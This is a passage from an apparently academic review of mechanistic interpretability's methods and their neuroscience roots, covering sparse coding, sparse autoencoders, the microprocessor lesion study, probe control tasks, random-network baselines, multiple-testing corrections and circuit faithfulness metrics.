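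During training, the program holds the pictures fixed while it searches for the best strengths for each image. After every hundred images, it changes the pictures slightly in whatever way would have lowered the cost.

Olshausen and Field trained a model with 192 image patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. The patterns started as random noise and settled after about 400,000 presentations. Most became short stripes, each with its own place, angle and width, much like the patterns that simple cells prefer. The stripes were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Principal component analysis, which has no sparsity term, produced patterns spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority did not resemble anything found in the cortex.

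Optimizing for accuracy and sparsity was therefore enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that it didn't account for cells that prefer movement in one direction, or for the more complicated responses of later visual areas. They had first tested their method on artificial images built from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped.

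A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined basis sets with more elements than the input has dimensions, so that the elements must overlap. Elhage and colleagues later studied the same arrangement in artificial networks and called it superposition.

### From word vectors to sparse autoencoders

Language researchers used sparse coding well before anyone applied it to chatbots. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes how Murphy and colleagues made sparse versions of word vectors in 2012. The sparse vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as the usual dense ones. In a third test, people saw a group of words that the vectors treated as related, plus one intruder, such as "elephant" among "one", "two" and "three", and had to pick the intruder out. Their precision was 92%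 with the sparse vectors, compared with 46% with the dense ones.

In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues reported a smaller gain, from 57% to 71%, on the same kind of task with other vectors. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. In 2017 Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to every layer of BERT, a transformer language model. Some of the patterns they found, which they called repetitive pattern detectors, may be related to the induction heads that Anthropic described a year later.

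Safety-motivated researchers turned to sparse autoencoders in 2022 and 2023, when they were looking for a way to undo superposition. The cost that a basic sparse autoencoder minimises is

L = Σⱼ [hⱼ − Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢⱼ]² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|, where zᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ + bᵢ)

Almost every part of this has a counterpart in the 1996 formula.

| Part | Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the method rebuilds | I(x,y), a patch of an image | h, the list of activations at one point in a model |
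| Dictionary | The pictures φᵢ | The directions dᵢ, each a candidate feature |
| Strengths | aᵢ, positive or negative | zᵢ, positive or zero |
| Charge for using an entry | S(aᵢ/σ), with several versions that gave similar results | The size of zᵢ |
| How the method finds the strengths | A fresh search for every image | One weighted sum per feature, then a rectifier |

Both methods have to control the size of the dictionary entries. Otherwise the program could make every strength tiny and every entry huge, which would avoid the penalty without making the description any sparser. Both can also use the absolute value as the penalty, which was one of the versions Olshausen and Field tried.

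The main difference is in the last row of the table. A search takes a lot of computation because the program must repeat it for every list of activations, both in training and whenever someone uses the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder learns weights W and constants b and uses them to compute an answer directly, but the answer is often worse.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions, from the discussion of superposition, shows how much a single step can lose. When the first two features are both at full strength, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87). A search that allows no negative strengths finds that (1, 1, 0) rebuilds this pair exactly. So does (2, 2, 1), because the three arrows cancel, but its penalty is larger. With λ = 0.1 the search gives (0.9, 0.9, 0), which is slightly too low because the penalty favors small strengths. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and many newer designs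 exist mainly to reduce it.

A rectifier that uses the three arrows as its weights gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the same pair. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The first feature's unit should give 1 whenever that feature is active, alone or with one other. Those three cases are stored as pairs that don't lie on a line, and a weighted sum plus a constant can equal 1 for all three only if it equals 1 for every input, including those in which the feature is absent. Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery, and experiments in which a more complex encoder recovered the features better.

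Moving from images to activations also removed a way to check the results. Olshausen and Field could compare the striped features they found with recordings from real cortex. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models have no independent record of what the features should be, and usually judge them by whether people find them meaningful. Meaningful features aren't necessarily useful, and sparse autoencoders have done badly against simpler methods in some tests.

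### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether standard neuroscience methods would work on a system people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502 family of processors, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing with acid, photographed the silicon, worked out how the 3,510 transistors connect and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

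Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each, which covers only the start-up, and could read every transistor at every moment.

They defined success using the three levels at which David Marr and Tomaso Poggio had said one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In the part of the chip that adds two numbers, the procedure is to add them digit by digit in binary and carry, and the physical parts are logic gates made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn all three levels, so a method that worked should have led towards an explanation those students would recognise.

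The levels matter for neural networks because an answer at one level doesn't give you the answer at another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Nobody guessed this in advance, even though the researchers had set the problem themselves and had all the weights.

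In the chip experiment closest to interpretability practice, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it permanently "on", then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) Donkey Kong doesn't start without some of the 186, but it would be a mistake to call these "Donkey Kong transistors". Each belongs to something like an adder, which Donkey Kong happens to need during start-up and the other two games don't. A fourth game might divide the transistors quite differently.

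The other methods gave similar results. Some transistors switched most often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, just as a simple cell responds most to a certain angle. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain regions. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in one of the games. A method that compresses the activity into six patterns found one that followed the chip's clock and another that tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. The clock and the read–write signal are real and important, but someone who knew only these results would not know that the chip fetches instructions, decodes them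 and carries them out one after another.

Jonas and Kording's chip was simpler than a brain in nearly every respect that mattered to the methods, with one kind of transistor, no noise and complete access, so they did not blame the poor results on its differences from a brain. They thought it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was executing, so that a deletion affected one operation at a time. They also wanted a better theory, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can look for one, and methods designed to find parts within parts.

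The forum post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses this study to criticize activation patching, which it treats as equivalent to a lesion. That comparison is a little unfair, because deleting a component shows only that it was needed, whereas swapping in an activation from a chosen prompt can also show what information the component carries. But the result of patching depends on which prompts the researcher compares, the same weakness that made the transistor counts misleading.

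### Selective neurons that the network doesn't need

Neuroscientists have often described a neuron by what it responds to most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether this is a good guide to a neuron's importance in image classifiers. They adapted a measure from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

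Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class of image it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 0.5 on everything else scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

The researchers, all at DeepMind, then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a much larger image network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Networks that had memorised their training images relied more on single units than networks that generalised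 to new ones.

The selectivity measure gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, although such a unit may be useful. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a measure that credits these units, and found much the same. They tested selectivity only for whole classes, such as "cat", not for smaller features, such as an ear. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods that neuroscientists and AI researchers share, uses the result to raise the open question of what does predict which units matter, if selectivity doesn't.

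Other studies complicated the finding. One confirmed it for single deletions, but deleting many units together suggested that selective units did help, perhaps because units duplicate one another's function. Another found that deleting units that strongly preferred edges at one angle did more harm than deleting units that didn't. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes such conflicts to relying on single deletions. Deleting a unit from a trained network can show whether the network uses it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units to work well.

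Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued more broadly in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and pictures, and seldom stated what result would prove them wrong. One of their examples, borrowed from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random static. A program that generates the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron. A researcher who saw only the square would describe the neuron wrongly and have no reason to doubt the description. Such pictures also encourage people to assume that the neuron has a clearly defined job and is typical of other neurons.

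Their list of studies that based claims only on visualisation or other qualitative evidence includes work by Olah and colleagues from 2017 and 2020. The description fits the 2017 article better than the 2020 circuits project. By 2020 Olah and colleagues were calling for falsifiable claims and had tested their account of curve detectors. The criticism applies better to the many neurons they described without such a test.

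Causal methods have since narrowed the gap. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses in mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than most of what Leavitt and Morcos were criticising. But it says that a properly testable claim about a fault in a model would need, among other things, a unit that stays the same from one case to the next and a prediction of what an intervention will do. The dispute over interchange interventions shows how hard the second requirement is, since Makelov and colleagues could agree with the Stanford group on the effect of a swap and still disagree about what it meant.

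### Sharkey's case that the field inherited a paradigm

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn held that a young field has no shared theory or methods until researchers settle on a paradigm, which they then use to solve puzzles. As failures accumulate, the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one.

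In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a forum post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, Sharkey (2025) claims that mechanistic interpretability never went through a pre-paradigmatic stage, because it took nearly all its concepts and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. These concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that representations can be added on top of one another.

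Sharkey finds the same continuity in methods. Searching for the images that most excite an artificial neuron resembles what Hubel and Wiesel did with living neurons from 1959, and turning off parts of a network resembles cooling or burning parts of a brain. Researchers in both fields have also celebrated finding neurons that respond to a particular person, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in neuroscience in 2005 and the "Donald Trump" neuron in AI in 2021.

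Within this paradigm Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that deep networks contain interpretable structure, but they had trouble with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey finds this odd, because neuroscientists had long known of such neurons in brains and called the phenomenon "mixed selectivity", with observations going back perhaps to 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, and researchers borrowed sparse coding, also from neuroscience. By mid-2025 Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis too, because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries kept splitting features into smaller ones, and results on practical tasks were mixed.

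Sharkey's proposed solution departs from neuroscience. Parameter decomposition, which Sharkey and colleagues have been developing, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. If one piece stores the knowledge that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the model's answers about anything else. A feature is then whatever property of the input makes the network use a particular piece. Sharkey said the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to count as a third wave.

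Sharkey admits that the argument is partly about classification. Anyone who regards the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. One reader with a neuroscience background also doubted how much of the inheritance really comes from neuroscience, because the main ideas date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers worked closely together, and because every science tests a system by turning something up or down. This is a strong objection to crediting neuroscience with ablation, but a weak one for sparse coding, which can be traced to a model of the visual cortex.

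Another reader of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asked why it left out explainable AI. The reader found it questionable that Olah's term "mechanistic interpretability" had served to distance the work from methods with known weaknesses, since mechanistic methods kept failing in the same ways. The reader recommended the literature on explainable AI and causal discovery as easier to learn from than neuroscience.

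The complaint is mostly fair. Sharkey does count early visualisation papers from 2013 in the first wave, and Leavitt and Morcos list one of them among the sources of saliency methods, so the account includes some of the ancestry under another label. But it omits the research that exposed the weaknesses of saliency maps, which would have been useful to people about to judge sparse autoencoders by how meaningful their features looked. The same reader pointed Sharkey to the microprocessor study, which raises doubts about neuroscience's methods that would also apply to interpretability if the field inherited those methods.

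Asked what practical difference the comparison with neuroscience made, Sharkey said that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the community some time, though not a huge amount, and that mechanistic interpretability had since become the richer source of ideas.

### Superposition in brains and networks

Ideas have also passed from interpretability to neuroscience. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues try to explain why superposition arises and when researchers can undo it. The 2025 preprint details the framework's three steps.

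They start from identifiability theory, which asks when a learner can recover the hidden causes of its data. A theorem by Reizinger and colleagues covers networks trained to sort things into categories. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, and if training reaches the best possible result, the network's activations are a linear mixture of the hidden causes. Each cause then has its own direction, but not necessarily its own neuron. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a network's activations for pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. Adding the activations for the first two pictures gives approximately the activations for the third, whereas adding their pixels doesn't give the third picture.

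Compressed sensing then supplies a condition for unmixing the causes. If at most K of N features are active at once, the network needs roughly

M > K log(N/K)

dimensions, up to a constant factor. With a million possible features and a hundred active at a time, the right-hand side is about 920, fewer than the thousands of dimensions in a large language model. Because nobody knows the features in advance, a third step checks the results by how well people can interpret them, using tasks such as finding the intruding word.

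The theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden causes, so it doesn't cover superposition, where the network has fewer. Klindt and colleagues list this among the preprint's limitations. The last step is also less solid than it looks when reported as a percentage, because people's judgments depend on context. Given "apple", "orange" and "android", someone thinking of fruit will reject "android", while someone thinking of phones will reject "orange". Simple addition also loses information about what belongs to what, because "a blue triangle and a red square" has the same parts as "a blue square and a red triangle".

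The framework bears on an old dispute in neuroscience over whether single neurons represent particular things or only whole populations do. Klindt and colleagues think the answer may vary between brain areas. They want to know why population codes are common in areas that control movement but appear less often in visual areas. In an earlier study, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues reported evidence of superposition in both brain recordings and artificial networks.

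Researchers now use sparse dictionaries to study brains. *Disentangling Superpositions* uses them to predict brain activity from language models' representations of words. Meanings overlap in those representations, so different combinations of meanings can predict the same brain scan equally well, and researchers can't tell which combination a brain region responds to. The paper therefore converts the representations into sparse concepts first. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla replaced networks' neurons with sparse autoencoder features and found that the networks then usually resembled one another, and the brain's visual responses, more closely. Comparing neurons may miss these similarities because two systems can store the same features in different overlapping arrangements.

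### What complete access changes

A researcher who has a network's weights can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly, and make a thousand copies with a different alteration in each. Neuroscientists can do almost none of this. Sharkey and colleagues say that biology doesn't allow this degree of access and control, and it would be reasonable to hope that warnings from neuroscience don't apply to neural networks.

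Some of the warnings from neuroscience do lose much of their force for artificial networks. The first thing Jonas and Kording wished for was control over the instructions their chip was executing, and prompts provide a version of this. For example, two sentences that differ only in whether "key" is singular or plural make a model perform nearly the same computation twice. Deleting neurons couldn't show whether networks need selective ones, but anyone who can afford to train new networks can test this by discouraging selectivity during training. Parameter decomposition is possible only because researchers know every weight. Sharkey suspects that neuroscientists have never settled on such an approach because the strength of a living synapse is much harder to measure than the activity of a neuron.

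The warning that more data alone doesn't bring understanding still holds, because Jonas and Kording also had complete access to the system they studied. Adam Shai went further in a comment on Sharkey's post, arguing that limited progress is weak evidence that the framework inherited from neuroscience is wrong, since researchers have for several years had capable artificial systems that are easy to experiment on. Sharkey thought current ideas were closer to the right framework than Shai did.

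Deletion experiments can also still mislead, a problem that copying can reduce but not remove. A component may matter for one set of prompts for a reason that has little to do with those prompts, like the transistor that only Donkey Kong needed. Researchers can test more kinds of prompt, as DeepMind's researchers did with Chinchilla, but nobody can list all the tasks a language model performs. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, could in principle have run every game ever written for the chip. The hydra effect also has a parallel in brains, where healthy regions can take over from damaged ones.

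Access to a system also doesn't provide a correct answer to check an explanation against. Engineers designed the chip, so they could say at once that the "Donkey Kong transistor" was a mistake. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems like this before trusting them on brains, and interpretability researchers have done something similar by training small networks with known features or a planted objective. Success on these doesn't guarantee success on a model that nobody designed piece by piece. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that engineers can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether a hierarchy of modules could summarise it at all. The same is true of a large language model, even with access to all its weights.

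## Random networks, control tasks and statistical tests

Researchers knew the correct explanation of Jonas and Kording's chip, but they don't have one for a large neural network. They can, however, give a network random weights so that it has learned nothing. If a method still gives a convincing explanation of that network, the explanation must come from something other than learning, such as the input, the network's architecture or the method itself. Since 2018, researchers have run checks of this kind on saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and each time the results have raised doubts about the methods.

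### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

The first of these checks to become well known came from explainable AI. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output one block of layers at a time. They redrew the saliency map after each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. For example, if a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map.

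They also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They pointed out that if an explanation of diagnoses from CT scans stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

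Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without any training.

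Two methods that multiply the gradient by the input, one of them the popular integrated gradients, gave a mixed result. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of weights, because the bird was in the input. When the researchers ignored the signs of the values, the maps from before and after randomisation still agreed. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

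*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. The experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. A failure on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't prove that a method always ignores the network. A pass shows that a map depends on the weights, but it can't show that the map is correct, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

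### Random labels for probes

NLP researchers were already using untrained networks as a control for probes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined

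selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were about equally accurate on real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned meaningless tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that the model had organised words by grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered that accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled the selectivity. Dropout, the usual remedy for memorising, switches off random parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably help. When the task was to find which word each word in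 a sentence depends on, the large probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it to memorise.

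Other NLP researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed their design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and co-workers, objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task. The best model for such a task only memorises, so the task bears little resemblance to natural language. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It is the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to somebody who already has the activations, so it reflects the complexity of the probe as well as its accuracy.

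*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a way of probing a model through prompts and exposed a further difficulty with control tasks. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations contain no information about the random labels. But each label depends on the word, and the activations do contain information about the word. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises or that the words are easy to recognise.

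### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual metrics for sparse autoencoders can distinguish a trained model from a random one.

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description of it. A language model is then given passages with certain words marked, some correctly and some not, and uses the description to judge which markings are right. The score is the chance that it ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

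Heap and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared trained models with three kinds of random model: one with all its weights replaced by noise, one that kept only the trained word embeddings, and one left as it was before training. As a negative control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of each word, drawn anew every time the word appeared. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version with 100 million tokens of text, and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

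In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower. This agrees with a 2023 check by Anthropic, which found that such scores could separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The scores therefore separated trained from random versions worst in the largest model, although large models are the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

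The features themselves did differ, but the standard score did not reflect this. In random models, a feature tended to respond to one word or a few, in early and late layers alike. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues changed the paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that attributes the problem to the metrics. They state that they do not claim sparse autoencoders fail to find anything extra in trained models.

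They also explain why a random network has something to find. Text is sparse before any network processes it, because most words appear rarely. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D contains their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Sparse features in the input data are still there after the data passes through a random network, but their directions change. In experiments, small random networks even seemed to make the data sparser. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find real features in a random network, but it is a mistake to assume that training produced the features it finds.

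### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity correlated with the photographs. Scans divide a brain into many small volumes, and the researchers had tested each one without correcting for the number of tests.

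The same arithmetic applies to neurons. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link with sentiment and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance only 1% of the time. If no neuron has anything to do with sentiment, she should still expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

false hits. Now suppose 50 of the neurons really do track sentiment and her test detects 40 of them. The other 9,950 produce about 100 false hits, so fewer than a third of her roughly 140 discoveries are real. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, and the expected number of false hits across the whole search falls to 0.01. It also misses many real effects, so researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among all the discoveries.

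*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. Using 300 film reviews, it finds supposedly significant correlations between the network's activations and the reviews' sentiment. The paper treats this as the easy case, since correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network.

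For these they propose a test. Apply the method to the real network and record a score, T_obs, such as a probe's accuracy. Then apply it to B randomised networks, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

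They tried this on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on random versions of BERT. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations, following a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that looked for signs of a "world model". The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers added, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. With trained layers it stayed higher, and the difference was clear by the end.

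A probe's accuracy on a trained network thus reflects both what was already in the words and what the layers added. The Grenoble researchers warn against concluding that the other layers of BERT contain no grammar. Those layers do contain grammatical information, but much of it comes from the embeddings and would remain after passing through random layers.

### Explanations as estimates

The Grenoble researchers want more than an extra control. They propose treating an explanation the way statisticians treat an estimate, as something inferred from limited data that could have come out differently. A researcher would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation e then has an average error

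L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a probe, the questions concern what an activation says about a label. For causal abstraction, they concern the effects of swaps, and interchange intervention accuracy is exactly 1 − L.

If even the best explanation has a large error, the researcher was looking for the wrong kind of explanation, for example a single direction for something that needs several. Researchers should also report how much the result changes with other prompts or random starting points. They should name the alternatives they tested, such as random weights, shuffled labels or a half-trained copy of the model, because each rules out something different.

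Sebastian Bordt, who had criticised explanations in adversarial settings, made a related proposal in explainable AI. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), which he wrote with co-authors, argues that post-hoc explanations are statistics that summarise a complicated function. The Grenoble researchers agree for observational claims, but add that many claims about a network's internals concern interventions ("this component implements this step"), and a description of the function isn't enough to test those.

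### Two circuits that fit the same behaviour

Better statistics can't show which explanation is right if several fit all the evidence equally well. A question is identifiable if the available evidence would single out one answer. Locatello and colleagues' theorem on disentanglement is about identifiability.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example involving circuits. A network receives X, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A proposed circuit keeps some components and sets the others to zero.

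| Test | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce the network perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components but doesn't decide between A and B. No other general preference can decide between them either, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. When one component is forced at a time, only the circuit with both predicts every result.

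Interchange interventions can answer questions like those in the last two rows, because inserting A's activation from a run with X = 1 forces A to 1. They can therefore separate candidates that ordinary ablation can't. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but in a language model a back-up component may take over only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which swaps would reveal it. Maxime Méloux and co-workers searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the networks were random.

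Some philosophers doubt that there should be only one explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists similarly study cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these levels is the real one. This is a good argument for having several explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't justify accepting both "A alone" and "B alone", which describe the same level and contradict each other about what happens when researchers force A to 1. The Grenoble researchers accept that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but hold that once researchers have fixed the purpose, they can use the evidence to choose between explanations.

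### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers who propose a circuit usually report its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the whole model's performance on a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see how far the output moves. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices hidden in that procedure:

- the size of the parts, from whole layers to single neurons or sparse features
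- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of an activation: zero, an average, noise or a value from another prompt
- whether to do this at every word or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

The study compared earlier work on circuits, including ROME and Vig's research on gender bias, and found that no two methods made all of these choices the same way.

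The network with two copies of X shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose X is 0 half the time, and we test the circuit "A alone". If we set B to zero, the circuit matches the network on every input. If we instead take B from another input chosen at random, B is 1 in half the cases where X is 0. The output is wrong in those cases, so the circuit is right only 75% of the time.

In 2024, Claudia Shi, David Blei and colleagues added formal hypothesis tests to criteria of this kind. The Grenoble researchers regard this work as the closest existing version of what they recommend. The tests give researchers a principled way to reject a circuit that fits badly, but not to choose between two circuits that both fit.

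Vocabulary is another source of confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can each refer to different causal quantities in different papers. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A probe can show that refusal is predictable from a layer's activations. Steering can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. Somebody investigating a successful jailbreak needs to know what change would have made the model refuse that particular prompt. A researcher might say "we found the refusal feature" in any of these cases, but the evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next.

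Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers by what the method could show and what the wording suggested. In roughly half, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. This estimate comes from a pilot study and depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which the writers may not have intended. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's terminology being new and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

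In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) found that none of the ten papers they selected had a section on the assumptions needed to draw a causal conclusion. A second check of 30 papers also found none. Papers commonly offered a good faithfulness score or a strong ablation effect instead. Lin and Liu want authors to name their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Their other counts varied with the coding rules, and a missing section is only a rough sign of careless reasoning, but readers of those papers would have had to work out the assumptions themselves.

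### Exact measurements and exploratory work

One could reasonably object that statistics borrowed from brain scanning are out of place here. A scan of a dead salmon is noisy, whereas a neural network gives the same activations every time it processes the same prompt. A researcher who swaps one attention head on one prompt can therefore measure the effect exactly.

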